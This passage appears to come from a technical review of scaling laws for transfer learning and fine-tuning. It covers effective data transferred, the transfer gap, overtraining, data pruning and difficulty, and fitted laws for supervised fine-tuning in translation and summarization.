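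The ratio falls quickly as the fine-tuning set grows, because D_T increases only as the 0.18 power of D_F. Pre-training therefore replaces the most data, relative to the size of the fine-tuning set, when that set is very small.

### Ten times the model or a hundred times the data

The last two rows of the table have nearly the same effective data. One has a hundred times as much Python as the first row, and the other has a model ten times as large. Making the model c times as large multiplies D_T by c^0.38. Getting the same increase from fine-tuning data takes c^(0.38/0.18), or about c^2.1, times as much data. For c = 10 this is about 130 times as much, which Hernandez and colleagues round to 100.

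Equal effective data means roughly equal loss only when data is the bottleneck. "Scaling Laws for Transfer" showed this by substituting D_T for D in the joint formula of Kaplan and colleagues, where the data term dominates when data is scarce. A larger model trained from scratch on a small dataset gains almost nothing, while a larger pre-trained model keeps improving because its size also increases the effective data.

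The hundredfold figure applies to one pair of datasets. With the constants for pre-training on half text and half code, the same calculation gives a factor of about 9,000. Model size has the same effect in both cases, since b is unchanged, but extra Python adds much less to what the model learned in pre-training.

The substitution also suggests how slowly the loss falls as fine-tuning data increases. If Python followed the data exponent of 0.103 in the 2020 joint formula, the loss would fall as the fine-tuning data to the power 0.18 × 0.103, or about 0.019. Doubling the fine-tuning data would lower the loss by about 1.3%, which is near the bottom of the range that Zhang and colleagues later measured for translation and summarization. This estimate is rough because Hernandez and colleagues could not get the 2020 formula to fit their from-scratch Python runs.

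### Limits of the formula

Hernandez and colleagues took their training settings from earlier work on text and adjusted them little for code or fine-tuning. On the smallest datasets, training ended before the learning rate had finished warming up. They tested only transformers and only one target, Python. They also used raw code instead of labelled examples of a task. Other researchers later fitted separate laws for labelled examples.

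The formula also gives D_T = 0 for a model with no fine-tuning data, although a model trained on text can already predict some Python. To get around this, "Scaling Laws for Transfer" sets D_F to one character and estimates that a text model the size of GPT-3 starts with the equivalent of 370 million characters of Python. With other code in the pre-training mix, the estimate is 4.1 billion. Both figures are extrapolations to a model about 100 times larger and a dataset about 100,000 times smaller than those in the experiments.

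The same formula has produced very different constants in medicine. In *How Do Electrocardiogram Models Scale?*, Li, Bonassi and colleagues (2026) fitted it to six tasks using recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Their data exponents ranged from 0.42 to 2.59 and were larger on tasks close to the pre-training task, the reverse of the 2021 interpretation. The exponent for model size was negative on every task, so pre-training saved relatively more data for smaller models. Their models were classifiers pre-trained on labelled recordings, so this was not a replication of the Python study, but the results suggest that neither the size nor the sign of the exponents carries over between fields.

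Researchers still use effective data as a unit of measurement. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, compared training methods by how much task data a reference method would need to match each one's loss. With models of 150 million parameters and 4 million tokens of task data, mixing general web text into fine-tuning had the same effect as using 1.87 times as much task data for instruction following, 1.49 times for mathematics and 1.09 times for code. *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2025) adapts the power law to transfer between fine-tuning domains, replacing D_F with the amount of data from the other domains.

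### When pre-training hurts

In the 2021 study, the smallest models did better when trained from scratch than when pre-trained first, if there was enough Python data. For models with 1 million parameters, enough was more than about 100 million characters. Small pre-trained models failed to catch up even with 10 or 100 times the data that a model of their size needs to come close to its best loss. In these cases the effective data transferred is negative, which the formula cannot produce because all its factors are positive.

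Hernandez and colleagues call this ossification. They suggest that pre-training can make the weights adapt poorly, as an unusually bad starting point would. They did not test whether better training settings would fix this, and they note that large models might behave differently.

Training from scratch can also become the better choice for larger models, but only with far more data than most fine-tuning projects have. *ATLAS* (2025), a study of multilingual models with up to 8 billion parameters, found that fine-tuning a general multilingual model was more efficient until the training budget reached 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language.

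*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) found a different kind of harm, which comes from pre-training for too long. The study took checkpoints, or saved copies, of the model OLMo-1B from different points in its pre-training and fine-tuned each one to follow instructions. The checkpoint pre-trained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, and about 2% lower on ARC, a set of science questions, than the one pre-trained on 2.3 trillion, even though it had been better before fine-tuning.

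Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining. They argue that an overtrained model is too easily damaged by change, which is nearly the opposite of ossification, where a model changes too little. When they added the same amount of random noise to the weights of small models, it did more harm to those trained on more tokens. Past a certain point, this growing fragility outweighs the gains from further pre-training.

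Overtraining is more likely to harm a model's general abilities than its loss on the fine-tuning task. In a controlled experiment with 30-million-parameter models, Springer and colleagues chose the learning rate that gave each model its best result on the task. With long enough pre-training, error on general web text rose for four of the six tasks, including mathematics and code, while error on the task itself rose for only two, both classification tasks. The harm did not appear in 7-billion-parameter models pre-trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, though these had seen several times fewer tokens per parameter than OLMo-1B.

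The learning rate may matter more than the amount of text. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) examined a 3-billion-parameter model whose learning rate stayed constant for most of pre-training and fell only near the end. The damage from fine-tuning jumped when the learning rate began to fall, though they describe this evidence as correlational. In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) changed the schedule directly. Their models of 1 and 8 billion parameters did better after fine-tuning if the learning rate had never fallen, even when pre-training was very long.

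The amount of pre-training text could still contribute to fragility. In Springer and colleagues' small-model experiments, the learning rate fell to zero in every run, and the models with more pre-training were still more fragile. However, the longer runs also spent more updates at low learning rates, so the experiments do not fully separate the effect of more text from the effect of low learning rates.

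### The transfer gap

The 2021 formula for Python has no variable for the amount of pre-training. Mikami, Fukumizu and colleagues (2021), in *A Scaling Law for Syn2Real Transfer*, proposed a law that does. They pre-trained image-recognition models on computer-generated pictures and fine-tuned them on photographs. With the floor E included, which they left out for simplicity, their law is

L(p, f) = (A × p^−a + G) × f^−b + E

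where p is the amount of pre-training data and f is the amount of fine-tuning data.

Mikami and colleagues chose this form to match their preliminary runs. With enough fine-tuning data, the error kept falling toward the floor, however little pre-training the model had. With a fixed amount of fine-tuning data, more pre-training helped less and less, and the error leveled off above the floor. A law that added a pre-training term to a fine-tuning term could not match the first result, because no amount of fine-tuning data could remove the error left over from pre-training. Such a law may suit cases where most of the weights stay frozen, but these experiments updated all of them.

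G is the transfer gap. With unlimited pre-training, the term A × p^−a disappears and the loss becomes G × f^−b + E. If G is close to zero, a model with enough pre-training needs very little task data. If G is large, more pre-training of the same kind soon stops helping, and only task data can lower the loss.

In the image experiments, larger networks had smaller gaps. More varied images, with several objects or random lighting, usually reduced the gap too, but the error then fell more slowly as the number of images grew. Most of these experiments varied only the pre-training data, so they hardly tested the fine-tuning part of the law. They also measured classification and detection errors instead of cross-entropy loss.

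### Barnett's test on language models

Barnett (2024) tested the law on text in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, a paper for Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. Barnett took 15 checkpoints of Pythia 2.8B, a model with 2.8 billion parameters, saved after between 0.5 billion and 300 billion tokens of pre-training. Barnett fine-tuned each checkpoint on ten amounts of data from each of five datasets, for a total of 750 runs. In the fits below, p is the number of pre-training steps, each of about 2.1 million tokens.

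| Fine-tuning data | Transfer gap G | Pre-training exponent a | Fine-tuning exponent b | Floor E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional encyclopedia | 2.570 | 0.730 | 0.123 | 0.538 |
| Mathematics papers | 0.166 | 0.756 | 0.059 | 1.758 |
| Statistics textbook | 1.305 | 0.627 | 0.126 | 1.367 |
| Enron emails | 0.595 | 0.611 | 0.159 | 1.373 |
| House cat genome | 0.548 | 0.718 | 0.228 | 2.677 |

The pre-training exponent varies little, while the fine-tuning exponent varies by a factor of almost four and the transfer gap by a factor of more than fifteen. The gap is largest for the encyclopedia, a set of biographies from an invented world. Barnett generated them with GPT-3.5 so that they could not have been in the model's pre-training data.

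The law makes it possible to convert pre-training into fine-tuning data. Increasing pre-training from p₁ to p₂ lowers the loss as much as multiplying the fine-tuning data by

[(A × p₁^−a + G)/(A × p₂^−a + G)]^(1/b).

With Barnett's constants, doubling pre-training from 150 to 300 billion tokens has the same effect as using about 1.1 times as much fine-tuning data for the encyclopedia and about 8.5 times as much for the mathematics papers. The second figure is very uncertain, because the 95% interval for the mathematics gap runs from 0.00 to 0.17. Under this law, the multiple does not depend on the size of the fine-tuning set, f, but in the Python study it shrank as the set grew.

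Barnett also used the law to divide a budget between the two kinds of data. At the best split, the last dollar spent on either one lowers the loss by the same amount, which gives

(spending on fine-tuning data)/(spending on pre-training) = (b/a) × (1 + G × p^a/A).

The ratio is b/a for any budget if there is no transfer gap, but with a gap, the share of the budget for fine-tuning data rises as pre-training grows. If the best plan includes 300 billion tokens of pre-training, the ratio is about 9 for the encyclopedia and 0.4 for the mathematics papers. These calculations assume a model of fixed size built for a single task, whereas developers usually spread the cost of pre-training over many tasks.

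Barnett proposed using the transfer gap to forecast which tasks will be hard to automate because data is scarce. In robotics, for example, task data is expensive and internet text is cheap. A small gap between them would suggest that more pre-training could make up for the shortage, while a large gap would mean that more task data has to be collected. Barnett considered it premature to draw firm conclusions about automation from five datasets and one model. Also, if larger models have smaller gaps, as in the image experiments, a gap measured on a small model would overstate the task's difficulty for a large one.

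The cat genome result shows a problem with treating G as a distance. DNA sequences have little in common with English text, so Barnett expected a large gap. The estimate was 0.548, slightly below the 0.595 for the Enron emails, which were part of Pythia's pre-training data. Barnett attributes this to the genome having a high floor and little structure that the model can learn. A file of random digits would also have a small gap, because a model only has to learn that the digits are random. A small gap can therefore mean either that pre-training taught the model most of what the task requires or that there was little to learn.

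The genome's floor may be misleading because the model saw so little of the genome. Barnett's fine-tuning sets contained between 10 and 1,100 tokens, so even the largest would fill only about four of the 256-token passages the model processed at a time. Patterns that take millions of tokens to learn would look like unavoidable loss. The encyclopedia's floor was also uncertain. The 95% interval for E ran from 0.05 to 0.81, and a version of the law without a floor predicted held-out runs equally well.

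The small datasets also limit how well the fine-tuning exponents apply in practice. Barnett's largest dataset is shorter than many of the worked solutions that Liu and colleagues used as single training examples. Applying these exponents to 10,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each would mean extrapolating by a factor of about 9,000.

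## From 2021: theories of how difficulty shapes a scaling law

The laws fitted to pre-training and transfer describe how fast loss falls, but they do not explain why it follows a power law or why the exponent differs between tasks. One family of theories starts from the fact that a model learns some examples much sooner than others. These theories differ on what makes an example hard, and therefore on whether harder training data would change the exponent of a scaling law or only its constants.

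### A power law from fast and slow examples

Suppose that a model's error on one test example falls as e^(−rn), where n is the number of training examples and r is how fast the model learns that test example. After 1,000 training examples, the error is 0.00005 if r is 0.01 and 0.90 if r is 0.0001. An exponential eventually falls much faster than a power law, but the average error over many test examples can still follow a power law if their values of r vary enough.

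Let the speeds follow a Gamma distribution with shape b and scale 1, whose density is r^(b−1) × e^(−r)/Γ(b). When b is below 1, much of the distribution lies close to zero, so there are many slow examples. The average error is

∫ e^(−rn) × r^(b−1) × e^(−r)/Γ(b) dr = (1 + n)^(−b),

which is almost exactly a power law with exponent b. With b = 0.3, the average error is 0.126 at 1,000 training examples and 0.063 at 10,000, so ten times as much data halves it.

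The slow examples cause this. At 10,000 training examples, the 7% of test examples with speeds below 1/10,000 account for 92% of the remaining error. The next table shows the average without the test examples whose speeds are below 0.001, about 14% of the total.

| Training examples | Average error, all test examples | Average error without the slowest 14% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.250 | 0.132 |
| 1,000 | 0.126 | 0.012 |
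| 10,000 | 0.063 | 0.0000002 |

Without the slow examples, the average falls at least as fast as e^(−0.001n), so it no longer follows a power law. Any distribution, not just the Gamma, gives the same exponent if the share of examples slower than r shrinks as r^b for small r.

This is only an illustration, and it concerns test examples. Leaving out the slow ones makes the curve steeper because it removes questions the model cannot yet answer. The illustration does not show which examples to train on, since n counts training examples regardless of difficulty. A theory has to explain what determines the speeds in order to show that.

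### Difficulty as rarity

*Learning Curve Theory* (Hutter, 2021) derived learning speeds from how often things occur in the data. Standard theory for models with a fixed number of parameters usually gives exponents of 1/2 or 1, but the measured exponents for large neural networks were below 1/2. Hutter looked for the simplest model that could produce these smaller exponents.

In this model, each example has a single feature, such as a word, which completely determines its label. The learner memorizes every feature and label it has seen and fails on any new feature. If feature i occurs with probability θ_i, the expected error after n examples is

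error = Σ θ_i × (1 − θ_i)^n.

Each term is the probability that a feature is missing from the training set and then appears in the test. For a rare feature, (1 − θ_i)^n is close to e^(−nθ_i), so the learner masters the feature at a rate equal to its frequency, θ_i.

Word frequencies in ordinary text roughly follow Zipf's law, under which frequency falls as a power of rank. Suppose that the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to i^−(1+α). After n examples, the learner has seen most features with a frequency above 1/n, and there are about n^(1/(1+α)) of them. The total probability of the rarer features shrinks as that number to the power −α, which gives

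error ∝ n^(−α/(1+α)).

With α = 1 the exponent is 0.5, and with α = 0.1 it is 0.091, close to the data exponent of 0.095 that Kaplan and colleagues measured for language models. A smaller α puts more of the total probability on rare features, so the error falls more slowly.

If m features are equally common, the error instead falls as e^(−n/m), and if their frequencies fall exponentially with rank, it falls as 1/n. Hutter also tried the word frequencies from the first 20,469 words of a book. A power law fitted the curve reasonably well, but the error eventually falls faster than a power law because the sample contains a finite number of distinct words. The same happened in the Gamma illustration without the slow examples.

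The learner in this model cannot generalize from one feature to another. Hutter calls the model "totally unrealistic" as a description of deep learning but thinks it captures a true cause of the scaling laws. He leaves open whether the relation between α and the exponent holds outside the model.

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) replaced the features with skills. They suppose that each skill, which they call a quantum, is a separate unit of knowledge or ability that a language model either has or lacks. Continuing a numbered list might be one skill, and adding two numbers another. Prediction requires the k-th most used skill with a frequency proportional to k^−(1+α), and a model learns the skills in order of frequency.

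If each skill lowers the loss by the same amount wherever it is needed, a model with the first n skills has a loss above the floor proportional to n^(−α). The number of skills depends on the resources:

- **Model size.** If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, a model with N parameters can hold a number of skills proportional to N, so the loss falls as N^(−α).
- **Data.** If a model needs τ examples of a skill to learn it, then D examples are enough for every skill with a frequency above τ/D. The number of such skills grows as D^(1/(1+α)), so the loss falls as D^(−α/(1+α)), the same exponent as in Hutter's model.

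Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on an artificial dataset with 500 subtasks. Each input names a subtask and contains 100 random bits, and the network has to predict whether the sum of three particular bits, different for each subtask, is odd or even. The subtasks are equally complex but differ in frequency, with α = 0.4. As the training set grew from 10,000 to 5 million examples, the network's loss on each subtask dropped abruptly at a different point, roughly in order of frequency. The average loss over all subtasks fell smoothly as a power law.

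The evidence from real language models is weaker. Across six Pythia models, loss fell as model size to the power −0.083, which implies that skill frequencies fall as rank to the power −1.083. To check this, Michaud and colleagues took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted well. They grouped tokens with similar gradients (the directions in which training on a token would move the weights) and treated each group as a skill. The group sizes fell as rank to the power −1.24. They put the uncertainty in this exponent at 0.2 or more, so the result fits the theory but would also fit quite different exponents. Loss on most individual tokens also improved gradually instead of in one step, so either most tokens depend on many skills or the skills are not really discrete.

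If the size exponent is α, the theory predicts a data exponent of α/(1+α), which is always smaller. The exponents fitted in the original Chinchilla law have this order, although the data exponent is 0.28 rather than the predicted 0.25. In the laws of Kaplan and colleagues and in the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues, the data exponent is the larger one. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory also usually underestimates the exponent for the number of training steps.

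Part of the trouble may be that in this theory model size and data limit the number of skills separately, whereas larger networks learn more from the same data. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) kept the idea of skills but let the two limits interact, and its formula fitted runs on repeated data better than the original.

Skills may also depend on each other. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) combines Hutter's approach with data built from layers of rules, much as a grammar builds sentences from phrases and phrases from words. In the standard version of such data, the error stays high until the training set reaches about v × m^L examples and then drops, where v is the number of symbols, m is the number of ways to expand each symbol and L is the number of layers. Each additional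 layer multiplies the data required by m, so even a common example can be hard because of its depth.

### What rarity implies for training data

If difficulty means rarity, the choice of training data can change the exponent. In the derivation above, the training set and the test have the same skill frequencies. Suppose instead that a developer collects extra examples of rare skills, so that frequencies in the training set fall with rank k as k^−(1+g), where g is smaller than α, and leaves the test unchanged. The model then learns about D^(1/(1+g)) skills, and the loss above the floor falls as D^(−α/(1+g)).

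With α = 0.4, the exponent is 0.29 for a training set that matches the test and 0.36 for one with g = 0.1. The set with g = 0.1 has fewer examples of common skills, but still enough if the set is large. In a small set, examples of very rare skills may be wasted because none of those skills reaches the threshold τ. This extension of the quanta model assumes that skills are independent and equally easy to learn once there are enough examples.

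### Which examples to keep

*Beyond neural scaling laws* (Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues, 2022) presents a theory of pruning, which means choosing which examples to keep when shrinking a large dataset.

The theory uses a perceptron, one of the simplest learning machines. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and answers +1 or −1 depending on the sign of the total. A "teacher" perceptron with fixed weights labels random inputs, and a "student" perceptron tries to reproduce the teacher's answers. Pruning takes four steps:

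1. Train a student briefly on the whole dataset. This student, the probe, serves only to rank the examples.
2. Calculate each example's margin, y × (J · x), where J is the probe's weights, x is the input and y is the label. A large margin means that the example is far from the boundary between the two answers, so it is easy. An example with a small margin is close to the boundary and therefore hard.
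3. Keep a fraction f of the examples, chosen by margin.
4. Train a new student on these examples alone.

The final student's test error is the angle between its weights and the teacher's, divided by 180 degrees, so an angle of 18 degrees means an error of 10%. Sorscher and colleagues used methods from statistical physics to calculate this error for very large perceptrons, and simulations with 200 weights closely matched their calculations.

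They found that the best choice depends on the number of examples per weight in the original dataset. When data is plentiful, the student does better with the hardest examples than with a random selection of the same size. When data is scarce, the hardest examples are worse than a random selection, and the easiest ones are best. Easy examples show roughly where the boundary lies, which is what a student with little data needs. Once the student has this rough position, more easy examples add almost nothing, while examples close to the boundary help to locate it precisely. Liu and colleagues later found a similar pattern in fine-tuning (see the section on their 2026 experiments).

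Pruning can also change the shape of the scaling law. With randomly chosen examples, the error falls as 1/n, where n is the number of examples kept. If the developer always keeps the same fraction of hard examples, the error falls exponentially at first but then returns to 1/n. The exponential fall continues only if the developer keeps a smaller and smaller fraction as the original dataset grows. Each example kept then still provides about 1 nat of information about the teacher, whereas the information from each additional random example shrinks toward zero.

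The dataset size in the exponential curve includes only the examples kept. The developer still has to collect a much larger dataset, and label it if the ranking uses labels, so the savings are mostly in training.

The result also depends on an accurate ranking. If the probe's weights are 10 degrees away from the teacher's, keeping less than 24% of the examples in a large dataset brings no benefit. At 20 degrees, the limit is 46%. Below these limits, many of the examples that seem hard are close to the probe's boundary but not to the teacher's. Pruning therefore cannot keep getting more aggressive, and the power law returns.

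### Experiments with images

Sorscher and colleagues tested these predictions on image classifiers. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, they measured difficulty by how far a network's predicted probabilities were from the correct label early in training. As the original dataset grew, the best strategy again changed from keeping easy images to keeping hard ones. On CIFAR-10, on a set of photographed house numbers called SVHN and on the much larger ImageNet, error fell faster than a power law when they pruned larger datasets more heavily. On SVHN, the ranking from a network trained for 4 epochs was too poor for error to fall faster than a power law, but the ranking from one trained for 40 epochs did not have this limit.

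In one fine-tuning experiment, a vision model pre-trained on a large version of ImageNet did at least as well when fine-tuned on a selected 10% of CIFAR-10 as on all of it. Networks trained from scratch could lose much less of their data before performing worse. The pre-trained model may have already learned what easy images teach, so that even a small fine-tuning set counted as plentiful data. In the terms of Hernandez and colleagues, the effective data transferred was large.

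The gains on ImageNet were much smaller. Sorscher and colleagues compared ten ways of ranking its images by difficulty, and even with the best ones they could remove only about 20% of the images without losing accuracy. Pruning by any of the rankings also removed too many images from some categories, so they had to partly balance the categories. ImageNet's creators had already filtered out many uninformative images, which may have left less to prune.

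*Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues that pruning by any such score cannot beat a power law, because it generally fails when 30% or less of the data remains. Sorscher and colleagues expected the largest gains in this range. But their theory implies a similar limit for imperfect rankings, so the dispute is mainly about whether good enough rankings exist.

### Pruning text

In the perceptron theory, every label is correct, so a hard example is always informative if the ranking is accurate. But a passage of web text can be hard to predict simply because it is garbled.

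In *When Less is More*, Marion, Wang and colleagues (2023) pruned 7.6 billion tokens of web text by perplexity. They scored each passage with a language model of up to 52 billion parameters, kept the passages with the lowest, middle or highest perplexity, and pre-trained new models with 124 million parameters on each selection. All the models trained for the same number of steps, so models with less text repeated it more often.

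Keeping the easiest passages gave the worst results, and keeping those in the middle of the difficulty range gave the best. Training on the middle 50% of passages lowered test perplexity by 0.97% compared with the full dataset, and training on the middle 30% lowered it by 0.80%. These gains are small, about 0.01 nats or less. With models of 1.5 billion parameters, the gain was up to 1.5%, but random pruning also slightly beat the full dataset, so part of the benefit may not come from the choice of passages.

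The result supports Sorscher and colleagues' claim that easy examples add little when data is plentiful, but not their claim that the hardest ones are best. High-perplexity passages probably include both useful text and noise, and perplexity does not distinguish between them. The quality of the scoring model mattered here too. Using scores from the 52-billion-parameter model led to a test perplexity 2.2% lower than using scores from one with 124 million parameters.

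### Filtering and compute

Another disadvantage of a small selection of good data is that a long training run has to repeat it. Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, using models that learn to match images to captions and a pool of 128 million pairs from the web. They ranked the pairs by quality, mainly by how well the caption fits the image, rather than by difficulty. The experiment still shows that the value of a selection can depend on the length of training.

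A common filter that keeps about 10% of the pairs improved average accuracy on 18 tasks by 7.5 percentage points when the model processed 128 million pairs during training. Beyond about 450 million pairs, training on the unfiltered pool gave higher accuracy. By then, a model trained on the filtered pairs had seen each one about 35 times.

Goyal and colleagues fitted a power law to each quality band, with an exponent that shrinks every time the model repeats the data. On the first pass, the exponent was 0.18 for the best band (the top 10% of pairs) and 0.10 for the worst (those ranked between 30% and 40%). Doubling the data therefore removed about 12% of the error above the floor in the best band and 7% in the worst. After four passes, the best band was less useful than the worst band on its first pass.

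They combined these curves to predict the best filter for each amount of training, without training on the combinations:

| Pairs processed in training | Best share of the pool to keep |
|---|---|
| Under 100 million | Top 10% |
| 100 to 350 million | Top 20% |
| Over 350 million | Top 30% |

Runs with different filters followed the same pattern. A filter chosen in short test runs may therefore be too strict for the final run.

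The difference in exponents is less certain than it appears in the table. Goyal and colleagues used the same constant A for all the bands, so a difference in quality had to appear in the exponent or in how quickly repeated data lost its value. A fit with a separate A for each band might have given more similar exponents. Goyal and colleagues also note that the exponents might change if the pool were 100 times as large.

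### Difficulty as noise

*Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (Levi, 2026) treats difficulty as randomness in the answers. Its theory describes a simple kind of fine-tuning that keeps a pre-trained network fixed and trains only a final linear layer on the network's d output features. Each example's target is a number drawn from a normal distribution whose variance is small for easy examples and large for hard ones. The model gets one draw per training example and has to learn the mean.

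The variance of an example's target is s²/t, where s² is the same for all examples and t measures how easy the example is. The values of t follow a Gamma distribution with shape β/2 and scale 1. A smaller β means more examples with t close to zero, and therefore more very noisy ones. When β is greater than 2, the average variance is finite and equals s² × 2/(β − 2). With N training examples, where N is much larger than d, the squared error in predicting the mean is approximately

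L(N) = s² × 2/(β − 2) × d/N.

Difficulty changes the constant, 2/(β − 2), but the error falls as 1/N whatever the value of β. The constant is 2 for β = 3 and 0.5 for β = 6. The table shows the error for s² = 1 and 512 features.

| Training examples | β = 3 (more hard examples) | β = 6 (fewer hard examples) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,240 | 0.100 | 0.025 |
| 20,480 | 0.050 | 0.013 |
| 40,960 | 0.025 | 0.006 |

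The harder dataset has four times the error at every size, so it takes four times as many examples to reach the same error. If the test used noisy answers instead of the true means, the loss would also have a floor equal to the average variance, which is 2 for β = 3 and 0.5 for β = 6. In the notation of the one-variable law, difficulty would change A and E but not b.

When there are fewer examples than features, the error follows a different power law, whose exponent depends on the features and not on the difficulty of the examples. If β is 2 or less, the average variance is infinite and the formula does not apply.

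### Repeated attempts

In Levi's theory, difficulty does set an exponent, but the exponent applies to the number of attempts at test time. Suppose a model can try each problem k times and a perfect checker accepts any correct answer. If each attempt succeeds with a small probability p, all k attempts fail with probability close to e^(−pk). This is the curve from the Gamma illustration, with attempts in place of training examples. Averaging this curve over problems with very different values of p gives a power law in k.

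For a well-trained model, the share of problems that remain unsolved after k attempts falls as k^(−β). When k is large, doubling it divides this share by 8 if β = 3 and by 64 if β = 6. For a model with less training, the exponent is the smaller of β and a second value γ, which is inversely proportional to the model's error L(N). An undertrained model fails repeatedly even on problems that are not very noisy, so extra attempts help less.

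Since the error falls as 1/N, γ grows in proportion to the number of training examples. If γ were 1 with 10,000 examples, it would reach 3 with 30,000. If β = 3, training data beyond that point would not increase the exponent, though it would still reduce the number of failures somewhat. Levi concludes that a developer should spend on training until the exponent is close to its limit, and then on additional attempts.

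Levi tested the theory in two settings. One used CIFAR-10 images labeled by many people and treated their disagreement as noise. With a fixed network and a trained final layer, the error fell as 1/N, and the exponent for repeated attempts rose with N before leveling off. The targets were somewhat artificial because they were averages of the ten categories' code numbers, so confusion between categories 0 and 9 counted as far more noise than confusion between 3 and 4.

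In the other test, a small language model learned from a larger model's solutions to between 10 and 6,309 grade-school math problems. The exponent for repeated attempts again rose and leveled off. The error on single answers was unstable and fell only modestly, so this test supports the prediction about repeated attempts better than the prediction about the 1/N slope.

### Exponent or constant

The theories disagree about how harder data changes the scaling law. If hard examples are those that require rare features or skills, the frequency of those features or skills determines the exponent. If hard examples are those with noisy answers, and the noise has finite variance, they change only the constant and the floor.

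The difference matters more as the dataset grows. In the noise example, the harder dataset always needs four times as many examples. In the rarity example, the exponents were 0.29 for a training set that matched the test and 0.36 for one with more examples of rare skills. If both sets start at the same loss, making the set with more rare skills 10 times as large lowers the loss as much as making the other set 19 times as large. Making it 100 times as large lowers the loss as much as making the other 350 times as large. A small experiment could therefore show little difference between two datasets whose losses diverge widely at larger sizes.

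When Hutter also added noisy labels to the model of rare features, the squared error gained a constant floor and a term that falls as 1/n, but the exponent from the rare features stayed the same. Because that exponent is below 1, the error from rare features falls more slowly than the 1/n term and eventually makes up most of the error above the floor.

In the perceptron theory, hard examples are neither rare nor noisy. Keeping a constant fraction of hard examples as the dataset grows does not change the long-run exponent, but making the selection stricter as it grows can make error fall faster than a power law.

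The usual measures of difficulty, loss and failure rate, do not distinguish between these cases. A high loss can come from a rare method or from arbitrary wording, and a high failure rate can come from a missing skill or a wrong answer key. Two datasets with the same average loss or failure rate could therefore have different scaling laws.

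## From 2024: scaling laws fitted to supervised fine-tuning

Researchers need a reliable exponent for fine-tuning on data of constant difficulty before they can test whether harder examples change it. Starting in 2024, several groups fitted scaling laws to the results of fine-tuning on labeled examples, such as sentences paired with their translations. They varied the number of examples and the model size, but mostly did not vary difficulty.

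### Translation and summarization

Zhang and colleagues at Google pre-trained two sets of models with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 billion parameters, one on English and German text and the other on English and Chinese. They fine-tuned them on up to 4.5 million examples for English-to-German translation, up to 25 million for English-to-Chinese translation, and up to 900,000 for summarizing news in four languages.

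They compared full fine-tuning with rank-4 LoRA and with prompt tuning, which leaves the model unchanged and trains 100 vectors placed before every input. For LoRA and prompt tuning, they used between 8,000 and 100,000 examples. They ran each setting on three random subsets and averaged the results.

For a single model, the power law with a floor fitted well. To include a second factor, they proposed

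L(X, D) = A/(X^a × D^b) + E

where D is the number of fine-tuning examples. X can be the number of parameters in the model, the number of pre-training tokens, or the number of parameters that LoRA or prompt tuning adds. Zhang and colleagues report perplexity, but their constants give values close to 1 for translation, and a perplexity of 1 would mean perfect prediction. The fitted values therefore seem to be losses in nats.

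| Task and method | Exponent for model size | Exponent for pre-training data | Exponent for fine-tuning data | Floor E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German, full | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| English–German, LoRA | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.081 | 0.62 |
| English–German, prompt | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.051 | 0.62 |
| English–Chinese, full | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 1.00 |
| English–Chinese, LoRA | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.025 | 0.73 |
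| English–Chinese, prompt | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.015 | 0.77 |
| Summarization, full | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.087 | 0.98 |
| Summarization, LoRA | 0.11 | 0.073 | 0.030 | 0.20 |
| Summarization, prompt | 0.10 | 0.069 | 0.025 | 0.0005 |

With full fine-tuning on English–German translation, doubling the number of examples removes about 10% of the loss above the floor, and doubling the model's size removes about 30%. With LoRA on English–Chinese, the reductions are about 2% and 19%.

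Adding more trainable parameters to LoRA or prompt tuning made almost no difference, with exponents between −0.002 and 0.004. O'Neill and colleagues later found a similar plateau. LoRA's loss was 0.006 to 0.010 nats higher at rank 8 than at rank 64, but raising the rank from 64 to 128 changed it by less than 0.001 nats.

### Multiplying or adding

The alternative is to add the two effects, as in the Chinchilla law: A/X^a + B/D^b + E. Doubling the examples then lowers the loss by the same number of nats in every model. Under the multiplicative formula, doubling removes the same percentage of the loss above the floor, so the loss falls by fewer nats in a larger model, which is already closer to the floor. With that formula's constants for full fine-tuning on English–German, going from 1 million to 2 million examples lowers the loss by about 0.031 nats in a 1-billion-parameter model and 0.011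 in an 8-billion-parameter one.

This is the opposite of what Videau and colleagues found in pre-training, where extra data usually helped larger models more. A possible reason is that a larger pre-trained model can already do more of the task and has less to learn from the examples.

Zhang and colleagues tested both formulas by predicting the results of runs they had left out of the fit. The table gives the average error across fine-tuning methods.

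| Task | Second factor | Multiplicative | Additive |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | Model size | 0.0048 | 0.0079 |
| English–German | Pre-training data | 0.0068 | 0.0069 |
| English–Chinese | Model size | 0.018 | 0.022 |
| English–Chinese | Pre-training data | 0.0049 | 0.0051 |
| Summarization | Model size | 0.014 | 0.013 |
| Summarization | Pre-training data | 0.007 | 0.005 |

The multiplicative formula has a clear advantage only in the first row, mostly because of full fine-tuning, where its error was 0.0052 and the additive formula's was 0.012. The additive formula was slightly better for LoRA on the same task, and it was also better on summarization. Zhang and colleagues chose the multiplicative formula because its average error was slightly lower. It also has one fewer constant, but their results don't rule out the additive formula.

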